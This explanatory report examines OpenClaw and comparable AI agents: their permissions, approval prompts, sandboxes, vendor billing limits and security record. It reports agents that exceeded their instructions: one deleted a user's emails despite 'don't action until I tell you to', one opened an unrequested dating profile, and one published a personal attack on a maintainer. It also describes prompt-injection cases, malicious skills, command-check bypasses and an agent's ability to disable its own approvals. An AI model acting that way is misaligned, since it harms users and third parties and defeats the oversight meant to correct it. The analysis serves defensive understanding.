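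Many of the successes are less alarming than the totals suggest. Of OpenClaw's 40 successes, 26 involved gathering information about a computer or network, often with commands that an owner might use to diagnose slow Wi-Fi. QClaw's results are more serious because it completed 12 of 14 tasks that involved obtaining credentials and 12 of 15 that involved sending data out.

The programs in the table used different models, so their results can't be used to rank them. OpenClaw's 40 successes came with GPT-5.4 mini. With that model, OpenClaw completed none of the credential tasks, but with Kimi K2.5 it completed 29 percent of them. The program also affects the results. With Kimi K2.5, KimiClaw succeeded in 67 percent of the tasks that involved moving from one computer to another, while OpenClaw succeeded in 8 percent.

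An attacker who cannot message the agent can still put text where the agent will read it. OpenClaw marks the web pages it fetches as untrusted, but Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva found that it did not do the same for shared contacts. OraCore's *OpenClaw fixes let you block agent phishing* explains that a contact card could therefore carry instructions that looked to the model like part of the conversation. Lucas reports in *OpenClaw AI Agent Exploited Through Hidden Contact Prompts and Social Engineering* that version 2026.4.23 fixed this. He also describes a test with believable phishing emails, in which a single email was enough to make an agent forward database credentials and customer data to an outside address.

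Marking text as untrusted would probably not have stopped those emails, since much of an email assistant's job is answering requests from other people. An approval prompt before the agent writes to a new address would have stopped them, provided the operator read it. Narrower access would have kept the agent from forwarding the database credentials even if nobody was paying attention, because it could not have read them.

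OpenClaw's developers suggest a variant of this for operators who need the agent to handle strangers' text. A separate *reader agent* with few or no tools summarises the text, and the main agent receives only the summary. A manipulated reader agent cannot run commands, though its summary could still mislead the main agent. The operator must also limit messages between the two, because by default agents on the same gateway can contact each other.

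### Malicious skills

A malicious skill contains an attacker's text, which the operator installs voluntarily. The security company Koi audited the ClawHub marketplace in early 2026 and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, or 12 percent, were malicious. Later counts reached 1,184 malicious skills, but the marketplace was growing, so the malicious share did not necessarily rise. Neither count measures how many people installed these skills.

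McCauley and colleagues describe several skills that instructed OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and personal data from Macs. In early February, anyone with a GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, and users had no reliable way to tell a service's official skill from an imitation.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines a malicious skill that delivered malware in two stages. The skill worked through instructions in the model's context and bypassed OpenClaw's check on shell commands, so an approval prompt attached to that check would never have appeared.

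Approval prompts are weak protection even when they appear. Someone who has just installed a calendar skill expects it to run a few commands and will probably approve them. A *plugin* adds code to the gateway itself, and that code can run without any action by the model. By May 2026, OpenClaw scanned plugins for dangerous code and by default blocked those with critical findings.

OpenClaw's security policy treats installed plugins as trusted, so it does not count a plugin's harmful behaviour alone as a vulnerability in OpenClaw. This resembles the policy's rule on prompt injection, but is easier to defend because the operator chose to install the plugin. The project does accept responsibility for checking its marketplace, ClawHub, which its security programme covers.

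Narrower access would have limited the harm in most of these cases. A password stealer, for example, could take little from a sandbox that holds no passwords. But a skill often needs real access to be useful. A malicious mail skill can misuse the mailbox it was installed to manage, so the only effective protection against such a skill is not to install it.

### Flawed and exposed software

Some attacks can succeed even if the model makes no mistake. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) records that researchers at the security company DepthFirst discovered a flaw in OpenClaw in late January 2026. The public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-25253. If an operator opened a malicious web page, the attacker could take over the operator's access to the gateway and run commands on the gateway's machine.

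Keeping the gateway on loopback did not prevent this, because the operator's own browser made the connection. Approval prompts did not either, since an attacker with the operator's rights could turn them off. Only an update removed the flaw, although running the agent on an almost empty computer limited the possible damage. The developers released a fix quickly. McCauley and colleagues describe what seems to be the same flaw and credit the company Ethiack with disclosing it. In early February, they estimated that about a third of the gateways they had found on the public internet still lacked the fix.

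Hurried fixes also caused problems. In *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user kykeonaut, Steinberger explained that an earlier fix had added a check to one way of approving new devices but not to another. Someone who already had limited access to a gateway could use this gap to grant administrator rights to a device. Steinberger rejected the claim that any stranger on Telegram could have done so.

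Suwansathit and colleagues classified all 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The gateway's network connection accounted for 121 of them, including seven critical ones, and the connections to chat apps for 119. Many flaws in the chat connections arose because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by details, such as a name, that users of the chat app could change. A stranger who copied the right detail could get past the list of approved senders and give the agent orders.

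Another 77 advisories concerned the rules for shell commands. OpenClaw compared the text of each command with the operator's list, but the same command can be written in many ways, and some of these got past the comparison, so operators who had turned on approval prompts may have seen fewer than they should have. The researchers also showed that three flaws, none rated critical, could together let an attacker without a login run code on the computer.

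An advisory records a flaw that someone found, whether or not anyone exploited it. There are many advisories partly because many researchers were looking for flaws, and the first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Only 11 concerned the text that the model processes, which is where prompt injection happens. Injection may be more common than that count suggests, because the developers close reports that involve injection alone, so few of them become advisories.

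MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw and concluded that the most dangerous attacks may go beyond low-level bugs to abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy that turn its features against the operator. The advisories are compatible with this. Developers can fix a faulty login check once for everyone, but the agent is designed to have the shell access that makes a successful attack so damaging.

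### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails against instructions, without any attacker involved. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried OpenClaw for weeks on an unimportant test inbox, where it worked well, according to TechBriefly (2026). In February 2026, Yue connected a much larger real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue, who described watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026), could not stop it from a phone and ran to the Mac mini to end its processes there.

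OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states that the agent ignored Yue's commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's more specific explanation that the large inbox made the conversation too long, so OpenClaw compressed it and lost the instruction to wait. Weeks of successful tests had been misleading, probably because the test inbox was too small to trigger the compression. Yue had even removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that Yue could find in the agent's files beforehand.

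An approval prompt in the harness would have prevented the loss, because compressing a conversation does not change the harness's settings. Two hundred prompts would have been tedious, but the first would have revealed the problem. A login that let the agent read emails but not delete them would also have worked, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete.

Other agents had instructions so broad that their limits were unclear. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. Luo later discovered that it had created a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for matches on people's behalf, and was screening candidates. Luo had not asked for a dating profile, but MoltMatch was arguably a platform for agents.

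Narrower access to files would hardly have helped, since an agent needs little more than a web connection and some facts about its user to fill in a profile. OpenClaw's usual approval prompts might not have helped either, because they cover shell commands and an agent can register on a website through the browser. Luo would have needed a rule, enforced by the harness and not just written in the chat, that the agent could not open accounts in Luo's name without permission.

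In February 2026, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. The attack harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with the agent. Readers of the post could not tell whether the agent's operator had asked for it, encouraged it through the agent's standing instructions, or known nothing about it.

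The agent needed only a place to publish the post, not private files or administrator rights. The operator could have prevented the post by not giving the agent one. An approval prompt before publication would have given the operator a chance to stop the post, but it would not have protected Shambaugh if the operator had approved it.

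## Which outside limits remain when the agent is self-hosted

People who call these agents free of vendor-imposed limits may be making any of four claims: that no company sets the agent's tool permissions, that none decides what people may use it for, that none can switch it off, or that none limits what the model will do. In a typical OpenClaw installation, which runs on the operator's machine but uses a remote model, the claim about tool permissions is true and the other three are false or only partly true.

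### Four claims in one phrase

OpenClaw's operators can change any of the default permissions, and anyone can edit the code to remove a restriction. The command `openclaw security audit` flags departures from a secure configuration, but the operator can ignore the results. Model providers don't control the permissions either. Even when OpenClaw reaches Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, OpenClaw's settings govern tool approval, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*.

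OpenClaw's MIT licence permits any use, but an operator who connects a remote model also accepts the provider's rules. For example, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* applies the company's usage policy to all use of Claude Code. An operator whose agent does something that policy forbids has broken an agreement with Anthropic, even if every file and command involved is on the operator's own computer.

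No company can remotely shut down the gateway on someone's computer. But if the model provider closes the operator's account, the gateway has no model to interpret messages or choose commands, so the agent stops working until the operator connects another model. An operator who already has a second account can do this in minutes, because the agent's instructions, memories and skills are on the operator's disk, where the new model can use them.

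The least accurate claim is that no company limits what the model will do. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a provider can also decline requests on its servers. OpenClaw's documentation lists two categories of such refusals for Claude Sonnet 5.5, `cyber` and `frontier_llm`. When OpenClaw uses an API key, it opts in to Anthropic's fallback, which sends these refused requests to the older Sonnet 5. Other restrictions are more mundane. For example, operators can't turn off the reasoning Opus 5.5 does before it answers, and OpenClaw can't force the model to use a particular tool.

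### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | Whether the operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's developer | By changing models, or by modifying a model whose weights are public |
| Usage policy and account enforcement | The model provider | By moving to another provider, which has its own policy, or to a local model |
| Prices and rate limits | The model provider | In the same way, though a local model needs suitable hardware |
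| Rules of messaging and email services | The service, such as WhatsApp or Gmail | Partly, because the operator's contacts may not move too |
| Operating-system permission dialogs | The system's maker designs them, and the computer's administrator answers them | Yes, by granting the permission or changing the system |
| Moderation of the skill marketplace | The OpenClaw project | Yes, by installing skills from elsewhere or writing them |

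Price probably restrains ordinary operators more often than any usage policy does. Providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and an agent resends much of the same text each time it calls the model. A task that takes forty calls of 50,000 input tokens each uses two million input tokens. At the prices in OpenClaw's documentation, that input costs 20 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, 8 dollars with Opus 5.5 and 20 dollars with Fable 5.1. Discounts for repeated text can lower these amounts considerably, but the model's output costs extra.

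An analyst at the research firm Forrester used OpenClaw every day for coding, reviewing documents and reorganising files. In *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, the analyst estimated that paying by use would cost 25 to 50 dollars a day, or roughly 750 to 1,500 dollars a month, and found this unacceptable. Such costs can change what an agent does without changing its permissions. For example, an operator may turn off the agent's hourly heartbeat runs to save money without becoming more cautious about access.

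Messaging services can be harder to replace than models. WhatsApp's terms restrict automated messaging. If OpenClaw uses the operator's own WhatsApp account and WhatsApp blocks it, the operator loses their personal chats as well as the agent's channel. Operators can move the agent to Telegram or run their own mail server, but their relatives will probably stay on WhatsApp.

Permission dialogs do little to limit the owner of a private computer. macOS may ask before a program reads certain folders, but the owner can click "Allow". On a work laptop, the employer's administrators may have the final say.

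The OpenClaw project can remove a skill from ClawHub, but it can't stop an operator from copying the skill's folder from another website. Moderation therefore mainly protects people from installing malicious code unknowingly.

### Google and Anthropic restrict subscriptions

Operators can pay for a remote model by the token, using an API key, or through a subscription such as Claude Max. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and a usage allowance that the provider sets based on how people use its own apps. An agent that works day and night can use far more than a person would. In 2026 Google and Anthropic both restricted the use of their subscriptions in OpenClaw, but operators could still pay for both companies' models by the token.

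In February 2026, Anthropic changed its terms to explicitly ban the use of logins from Claude Free, Pro and Max accounts in other companies' tools, according to Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third-party tools*. About a week later, Google began blocking people who had used their login for Antigravity, its programming tool, to run OpenClaw. Some of them were paying $250 a month, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they had received no warning emails.

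Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had made the service much worse for other customers. In the same post, which appears in VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*, he acknowledged that some of the blocked users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. "Malicious" is a strong word for paying customers who thought their use was allowed.

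Users and Google disagreed about how much access was lost. Several users wrote that they had lost access to their Google accounts, while Google told VentureBeat that it had blocked only Antigravity. In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a suspended user quoted Google's support staff as saying that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and other services using the same private interface. That is more than Antigravity but much less than a whole Google account. The users may have reported in good faith, because the warning on their screens said that their Google account had been disabled.

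The support reply cited a "zero tolerance policy" and called the suspension irreversible, but Google announced on 27 February that it would reinstate users, according to PiunikaWeb. Google's terms for Antigravity still prohibit using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login, and doing so can lead to suspension. Google advises people who want to use Gemini in another company's coding agent to get an API key, according to a quote on the blog DeepakNess. In a later forum thread, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI*, two developers asked whether their software could start Google's own unmodified program instead. Another user thought so, but Google gave no official answer.

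On 4 April, Anthropic began enforcing its own restriction. It told customers that subscriptions would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw", according to an email that one customer posted on Hacker News as *Tell HN*. Customers lost a large discount, but they could still use Claude models in OpenClaw through their Claude login if they paid separately for that usage. They could also use an API key, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) noted.

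Boris Cherny of Anthropic described the decision as a trade-off that let subscriptions serve as many people as possible. In *Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions*, Steinberger accuses Anthropic of first copying popular features into its own closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source". Both explanations may be right, since agents use a lot of computing capacity and Anthropic benefits if customers choose Claude Code over OpenClaw. Steinberger's criticism also suited his new employer, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

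OpenClaw could get around the April restriction by using `claude -p`, a command that lets other software run Claude Code, because subscriptions still covered it. OpenClaw's *OAuth* documentation from May states that Anthropic staff had told the developers this use was allowed again.

In mid-May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents and `claude -p`, to start on 15 June. The credit would range from 20 to 200 dollars depending on the subscription, after which customers would pay API prices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* presented this as good news with a drawback. Many customers saw no good news in it, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes their angry replies. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI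 looms* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the change just before it was due to start, and suggests that competition with OpenAI and Anthropic's coming stock-market listing played a part.

The plan remains on hold. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps still draw on a customer's ordinary subscription limits. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Operators on those plans can presumably spend the credits in OpenClaw, because it can use the Claude API.

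Anthropic's standing terms are stricter than this practice. Subscription logins are meant for ordinary use of Anthropic's own apps, and outside developers may not send requests through them on their users' behalf. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice. However, customers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's simplest subscription route seems to fit this exception, because it starts the installed copy of Claude Code without reading its login. OpenClaw can also store a long-lived subscription login and use it to contact Anthropic's servers directly, which is harder to reconcile with the terms.

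For now, Anthropic tolerates the use of Claude subscriptions in OpenClaw, but operators have no lasting right to it. OpenClaw's developers warn that Anthropic can change billing and limits "without an OpenClaw release".

### OpenAI welcomes the same users

By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X on 2 May 2026 that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web put the total cost of running an agent this way at 23 dollars a month. It argued that OpenAI was trying to reach more users while Anthropic was protecting its margins. OpenAI already employed Steinberger and sponsored the project, so it had more reason than most providers to allow this use.

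OpenAI has made this offer mostly through public statements. Manifest, a software company, quotes OpenAI's programme for open-source developers, which lists OpenClaw as a supported tool, but notes that none of these statements is contractual. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes a more formal arrangement, in which subscribers can share their allowance with "eligible partner tools". Sharing is off by default, and the page does not name OpenClaw. Under OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, users can cap how much a partner tool consumes, and sharing does not give the tool access to their ChatGPT conversations.

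OpenAI could also change its mind. Its subscriptions have limits too, and Axios expects that every provider will eventually have to stop offering unlimited use.

In these disputes, the providers affected who could afford to run an agent, and for how many hours a day, much more than the access people gave it. None of the disputes was about what an agent could do on its operator's computer, and VentureBeat noted that Google did not present its restrictions as a security measure. An operator who lost a subscription could switch to an API key, at a higher price, and the agent would keep all its file permissions and its ability to run shell commands unprompted.

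Operators who use an API key can still lose access to a model. The Decoder reported that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving non-US citizens access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An operator in Vienna, for example, could have lost access to both even if they paid through the API.

### Running the model at home

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Tom's Guide's *I followed Sam Altman's tip and signed into OpenClaw* describes running a free model on one's own device as the usual alternative to paying for a hosted one. With a local model, no provider can receive the operator's emails, charge by the token or close the account. The model's developer also can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

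A local model still has its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights. But the operator can retrain the model to refuse less, or download a version someone else has modified. Operators can't do this with a model like Claude, whose weights are private. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, but a developer would struggle to detect a breach on a private computer.

The main drawback of running the model locally is that a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is much weaker than the best remote models, and small mistakes add up over the dozens of steps in an agent's task. A larger model needs expensive hardware.

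A model with fewer restrictions may also be more willing to help an attacker. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw completed more credential-stealing tasks with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model far too large for most home computers, than with GPT-5.4 mini. A comparison of two models can't establish a general rule, but the refusals that annoy an operator can also stop an attacker who has gained control of the agent.

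Using an open-weight model that several companies host is a compromise between running a model locally and relying on a single provider. If one company closes an operator's account, the operator can continue with the same model at another. Each host still sets its own prices and rules, and receives the text the agent sends.

Even with a local model, the agent depends on companies for its online accounts. If it manages a Gmail inbox, Google can suspend the account. Companies would have almost no control over an agent with a local model and no online accounts, but that agent couldn't clear a Gmail inbox or answer its owner on Telegram.

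### Company-hosted versions and forks

It can be hard to judge whether an agent is self-hosted when a company supplies both OpenClaw and the machine it runs on. Tencent, for instance, sells cloud servers and offers products based on OpenClaw. The answer depends on whether the user can change the agent's permissions and keep a version that the company would like to replace.

| Set-up | Self-hosted? | What companies can still do |
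|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw at home with a remote model | Yes | The provider can refuse requests, raise prices or close the account |
| OpenClaw at home with a local model | Yes | Online services can suspend the accounts the agent uses |
| OpenClaw that the user installs on a server rented from Tencent | Yes | Tencent can shut down the server, and the model provider keeps its powers |
| OpenClaw that Tencent runs and configures for a customer | No | Tencent can change the permissions, update the software or end the service |
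| A company's modified OpenClaw, with public code, on the user's machine | Yes | The company chooses the defaults and future updates, which the user can reject |
| A company's modified OpenClaw that the user can't reconfigure, on the user's machine | No, in any useful sense | The company controls the permissions and updates |

The two Tencent cases may use identical code. A customer who rents an ordinary server has administrator rights and can copy the agent's files to another company's server if Tencent objects. Someone who gets only a chat window and a few switches is using a vendor product, and their settings reflect which switches Tencent offered as well as what they wanted. Many offers fall between these two. A server with OpenClaw preinstalled counts as self-hosted if the customer can change everything on it, though many customers will probably leave the settings alone.

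A *fork* is a separately developed copy of a program. If a company keeps control of the settings and updates of its OpenClaw fork, the fork is a vendor product even when it runs on the customer's own computer. The strict definition of self-hosting is too broad here, because it includes an agent that the user doesn't control.

A company can also fork the agent for its own staff. The company is then self-hosting and can set the permissions as it likes, but employees who use the agent work under the limits their employer has chosen.

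OpenClaw's optional *cloud workers* feature can now run a session's coding on a temporary cloud machine instead of the operator's own, while the gateway stays where it was. The temporary machine receives credentials that expire after ten minutes and holds no lasting keys, and the gateway keeps the full transcript. This is still self-hosting because the operator controls the gateway and can turn the feature off, but the cloud company could interrupt a job.

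It is therefore more accurate to say, instead of "no vendor-imposed limits", that the operator sets the agent's permissions on machines the operator controls, but the companies that supply its model and online accounts can still limit or end those services. If the model runs locally, only the companies that provide the online accounts can still impose such limits.

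## How other open-source agents and vendor products set the same permissions

Suppose the person with the missing boiler invoice asks their agent to tidy the Documents folder, and the model issues a command to delete the "old-scans" subfolder and everything in it. By default, OpenClaw would run the command immediately. Hermes Agent, also by default, would recognise a bulk deletion and have a second model assess it first. NanoClaw would run the command inside a container, which may not contain the scans. Anthropic's Claude Code would usually ask the user before running it.

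The user may not have changed any settings in these cases. Hermes Agent can be self-hosted, like OpenClaw, and it runs commands with the same rights. OpenClaw's developers therefore chose not to include prompts, while developers of other agents for the same kind of user chose differently.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent on six questions

The table shows both agents' settings as of November 2026.

| Question | OpenClaw by default | Hermes Agent by default | Widest settings |
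|---|---|---|---|
| Where do commands run? | On the gateway's machine | On the machine where it is installed | OpenClaw can also use paired devices, and Hermes Agent can use a remote server |
| Which files can it reach? | Everything its account can open | The same through the shell, but its file tools refuse some files that hold keys | Either can reach the whole system if it runs as an administrator |
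| Can it send email and messages? | It replies in chat, and can send email once it has a skill and a login | It replies in chat, and can answer email once the operator connects a mailbox | Whatever the connected accounts permit |
| What needs approval? | No ordinary shell command | Commands on a danger list if a second model is unsure about them, and some scripts | Almost nothing |
| Can the operator turn approval off? | It is already off | Yes, for one session or for all of them | Hermes Agent still refuses a few commands |
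| Does it act on a schedule? | Yes, with its usual rights | Yes, but scheduled jobs can't run commands on the danger list | Hermes Agent can approve those commands automatically |

The two differ mainly in how they handle approval. Both can read files such as a tax return in the Documents folder, and both can start work while the operator is asleep.

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw handle email differently. Hermes Agent treats a mailbox as another chat channel. It checks that the sender is genuine and on the approved list, then answers with its usual tools. OpenClaw treats an incoming email as the trigger for an automation. A reader agent processes the email in a separate session, and the operator is supposed to restrict that agent's tools. OpenClaw's developers point out that the separate session doesn't restrict anything by itself. With that restriction, OpenClaw's arrangement seems safer, because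 even an approved sender may forward a newsletter that contains an attacker's instructions.

That description of the email features comes from a comparison OpenClaw's developers wrote in late August, based on the source code of both programs. They compete with Nous Research, the company behind Hermes Agent. They found that some Hermes sessions without a person present could approve dangerous commands automatically, but that criticism is out of date. According to Nous Research, by November sessions started by another program refused such commands by default unless someone could answer the approval request.

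### How Hermes Agent screens commands

Hermes Agent checks a shell command in several stages. It first compares the command with a short list of commands that it always refuses, such as those that wipe the whole disk or start a *fork bomb*, a program that copies itself until the computer freezes. No setting overrides this list. It then applies any prohibitions the operator has added. A programmer might add `git push --force*` to stop the agent from overwriting the history of a shared project.

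Hermes Agent next checks the command for dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder with its contents, erasing a database table, changing system files, or downloading a script and running it immediately. A command that matches no pattern runs without further review. If a command does match, a second language model can approve it once, refuse it or pass it to the operator. If the operator doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes Agent treats that as a refusal.

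Nous Research calls this mode `smart` and had made it the default by August 2026, according to its *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*. In the spring the default seems to have been `manual`, which asks a person about every command that matches a pattern. The change saves people from pointless questions. For example, a one-line Python program that prints "hello" can trigger the check because one line of Python could do almost anything, but the second model can approve it without asking the user.

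OpenClaw's optional `auto` mode also uses a reviewing model, which checks any command that isn't on a list of allowed commands. Hermes Agent runs any command that doesn't match its list of dangers. This causes fewer interruptions, but nobody can list every dangerous command in advance. Nous Research acknowledges that the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, for example when it starts a renamed program or a script.

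The list also mostly covers destruction and tampering. It has no pattern for reading a private file or for an ordinary upload to a website. If hidden text on a web page led the agent to send "old-scans" to a stranger instead of deleting it, Hermes Agent would probably not ask for permission. The list probably would not have saved Summer Yue's emails either, because it contains no commands for mail programs.

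Scripts are another gap because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files directly, without a shell command that Hermes Agent could check. When the request comes through a chat app such as Telegram, Hermes Agent therefore asks for approval of the whole script before it starts. If the operator types the request at the computer and is there to answer prompts, the script starts without this approval, and only the shell commands inside it go through the usual checks.

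Hermes Agent's tools for reading and writing files have their own rules. They block changes to the folder that holds the keys for logging in to other computers, and the operator can't lift this restriction from the chat. In August the tools could not write to `.env` files, where programmers often keep a project's passwords. By November they could write to these files but not read them.

These rules don't apply to the shell, which can still read or overwrite many of the same files. The file tools can also write to `config.yaml`, which contains the approval mode, and changes to that mode take effect immediately. Unless another check prevents it, an agent could presumably turn off its own approvals this way. A default OpenClaw agent can also change its own settings, but it already runs without approvals.

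Hermes Agent protects credentials somewhat better than OpenClaw by default. It removes the keys for the model provider and the chat apps from the environment in which commands run, and it masks text that looks like a key before the model receives it. OpenClaw's commands inherit the gateway's environment variables unless the operator sets up something stricter. Masking doesn't prevent a command from uploading a file of keys without displaying them.

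#### Permanent permissions and YOLO mode

When Hermes Agent asks about a command, the operator can allow it once, for the session or always. An "always" approval can be broad, and the documentation's example list of permanent permissions contains the single word `rm`, the command for deleting files. In OpenClaw, "Always allow here" covers only the exact command in the folder where the operator approved it.

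Operators can also run `hermes approvals suggest`, which searches the last 90 days for commands they have approved at least twice and proposes permanent permissions for them. It never proposes one for deleting whole folders, however often the operator has approved it. Nothing changes until the operator picks from the list. Some permanent permissions also apply to scheduled jobs, and a person who approved `git push` fourteen times while watching the agent may not want it to push unwatched.

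A user can type `/yolo` to stop Hermes Agent from asking about dangerous commands in that session. It displays a warning in the status bar while the mode is on, and a red banner if a session starts that way. Hermes Agent still asks before it fills in a payment card or a connected service exceeds a spending limit the operator has set, and it still refuses the commands on its short blocklist.

OpenClaw's documentation also uses the name "YOLO mode" for running commands without approval. Hermes Agent marks this mode with a red banner, but in OpenClaw it is the default for shell commands, so most OpenClaw agents run this way.

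Nous Research's blocklist in Hermes Agent restricts even people who run the agent themselves. But the code is under the MIT licence, so a determined operator can delete the list. Nous Research suggests that anyone with a legitimate reason to wipe a disk do it outside the agent, which is easier than removing the list.

#### Fewer checks in a container

If the operator sets Hermes Agent to run commands in a Docker container, the agent skips its check for dangerous patterns. Nous Research reasons that nothing in the container can harm the computer outside. That is mostly true, but the container doesn't protect the online accounts the agent can use. A skill for Google's office services, for example, can bring the operator's login token into the container. The token file is read-only there, but the agent only needs to read the token to use it. It could then delete calendar entries, or do whatever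 else the token permits, with fewer checks than it would face outside the container.

The standard container also has a network connection, unlike OpenClaw's default sandbox. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read and send out any credentials the operator passes in. Operators can still add their own prohibitions, which also apply in containers.

Nous Research calls its defaults secure, but describes the operator's prohibitions as a guardrail against an "honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends an isolated environment for protection against a hostile agent. The guardrail description is more accurate, because the checks would help with a model that misunderstands a request to "tidy up", but much less with one that follows an attacker's instructions.

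Hermes Agent also lets users undo file changes. With *checkpoints* on, it saves a copy of a project before changing or deleting files there, and `/rollback` restores the files. This could have saved "old-scans" even after a bad approval, if the folder was part of the project. Checkpoints are off by default, and they can't undo a sent email.

### NanoClaw and ZeroClaw

NanoClaw runs the agent in a container, where it can use only the folders the operator has shared. If the operator shares only a folder of recipes, the command to delete "old-scans" fails because the container has no such folder. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the command as dangerous, so it works even if the model wrote the command in an unusual way or put it inside a script.

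This makes NanoClaw's protection easier to predict than Hermes Agent's. An operator can tell from the list of shared folders the worst that can happen to the computer's files, barring a flaw in the container software. With Hermes Agent's danger list, the worst case depends on how well the patterns and a second model classify new commands.

The operator still has to choose which folders to share. Someone who wants help with tax returns, photos and letters will share most of what they wanted to protect. An agent with a mailbox login also has the same access to the mailbox from inside a container as it would outside one.

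After the release of OpenClaw 2.0, VentureBeat wrote that NanoClaw makes isolation more fundamental to how the agent runs and may suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent use containers only if the operator turns them on, and they typically run only commands inside them, while the main program stays outside.

OpenClaw's developers have argued over how much a remote environment helps. One version of the documentation said that OpenClaw's own cloud sessions change what an attacker can reach, while running only an agent's commands remotely does not. The current version is fairer to Hermes Agent and says that in both designs, what an attacker can reach depends on the tools, folders, network rules and settings the operator has chosen.

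ZeroClaw is less relevant to permissions than its reputation for security suggests. It is written in Rust, which is designed to prevent *memory errors*, in which a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't. Attackers can exploit these errors to take control of a program. But OpenClaw is mostly written in TypeScript, which already prevents most of them. No programming language would stop the agent from deleting "old-scans" if its permissions allow it.

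### Claude Code, Codex and agents on company servers

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the vendor products most like OpenClaw, because both can run commands on the user's computer. They are primarily tools for programmers, so they usually start from a project folder rather than from all of the user's personal files and accounts. But their permissions work in much the same way as OpenClaw's.

In Claude Code's default mode, also called `manual`, the user approves actions that no rule already allows. Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular tools, or switch to `bypassPermissions` mode, in which Claude Code stops asking about nearly everything. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the user's own prohibitions still apply in that mode, and there are a few actions that no mode approves automatically. Users can turn off one of the remaining prompts, the one for dangerous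 `rm` commands.

Codex has one setting for when it asks for approval and another for where its commands may write. With `workspace-write`, commands can change files in the project folder but not in the rest of the computer. A command to delete "old-scans" would fail at first if that folder is outside the project. If a task needs more access, Codex can then ask for approval, and a reviewing model can answer in place of a person.

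Codex users can also turn off approval prompts and give Codex full access to the machine. OpenClaw overrides this combination when an operator runs Codex inside OpenClaw in `auto` mode. OpenClaw's documentation rightly calls the combination unsafe, but that description applies almost as well to OpenClaw's own defaults.

The biggest difference between these products and OpenClaw is in their default permissions. A user of Claude Code or Codex can remove most of the restrictions in a minute, without the company's approval. Both companies offered options for this in 2026, but either could remove those options in an update, and users could not easily restore them.

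Other vendor products differ on the first of the six questions. ChatGPT Agent and xAI's Grok Bot work in a browser or on a computer that the company hosts, as InfoQ notes in its report on OpenClaw 2.0. Such an agent has no general access to the user's disk, so it can't delete "old-scans" unless the user has uploaded it or stored it in a connected account. A mistaken shell command damages the company's temporary machine. The machine's location makes little difference for email and calendars.

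An organisation that buys the product can set its own limits through controls the vendor built. In Claude's plans for organisations, an owner decides which *connectors*, or links to outside services, staff may use and sets a policy for the tools in them. According to Anthropic, permissions for individual roles can narrow this policy but can't go beyond it. An employee who wants Claude to send email may therefore find that the organisation allows it only to read email.

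| Agent | Usual treatment of a command to delete "old-scans" | What happens with the widest settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | It runs | It runs |
| Hermes Agent | A second model approves it, refuses it or asks | It runs |
| NanoClaw | It runs in a container and affects only shared folders | It deletes the folder if the operator has shared it with write access |
| Claude Code | The user decides, unless a rule already covers it | It runs, unless the user has forbidden it or a remaining prompt covers it |
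| Codex | The sandbox stops it if the folder is outside the project, and Codex can ask for more access | It runs |

### How the products have become more alike

For a while, OpenClaw stood out for combining chat, schedules and a shell. Companies soon wanted the same features, and Tencent's QClaw, for example, connects an OpenClaw-based agent to WeChat. Steinberger's complaint that Anthropic copied popular features into its own harness was partly about money, but it also reflects how quickly vendors' products were becoming more like OpenClaw.

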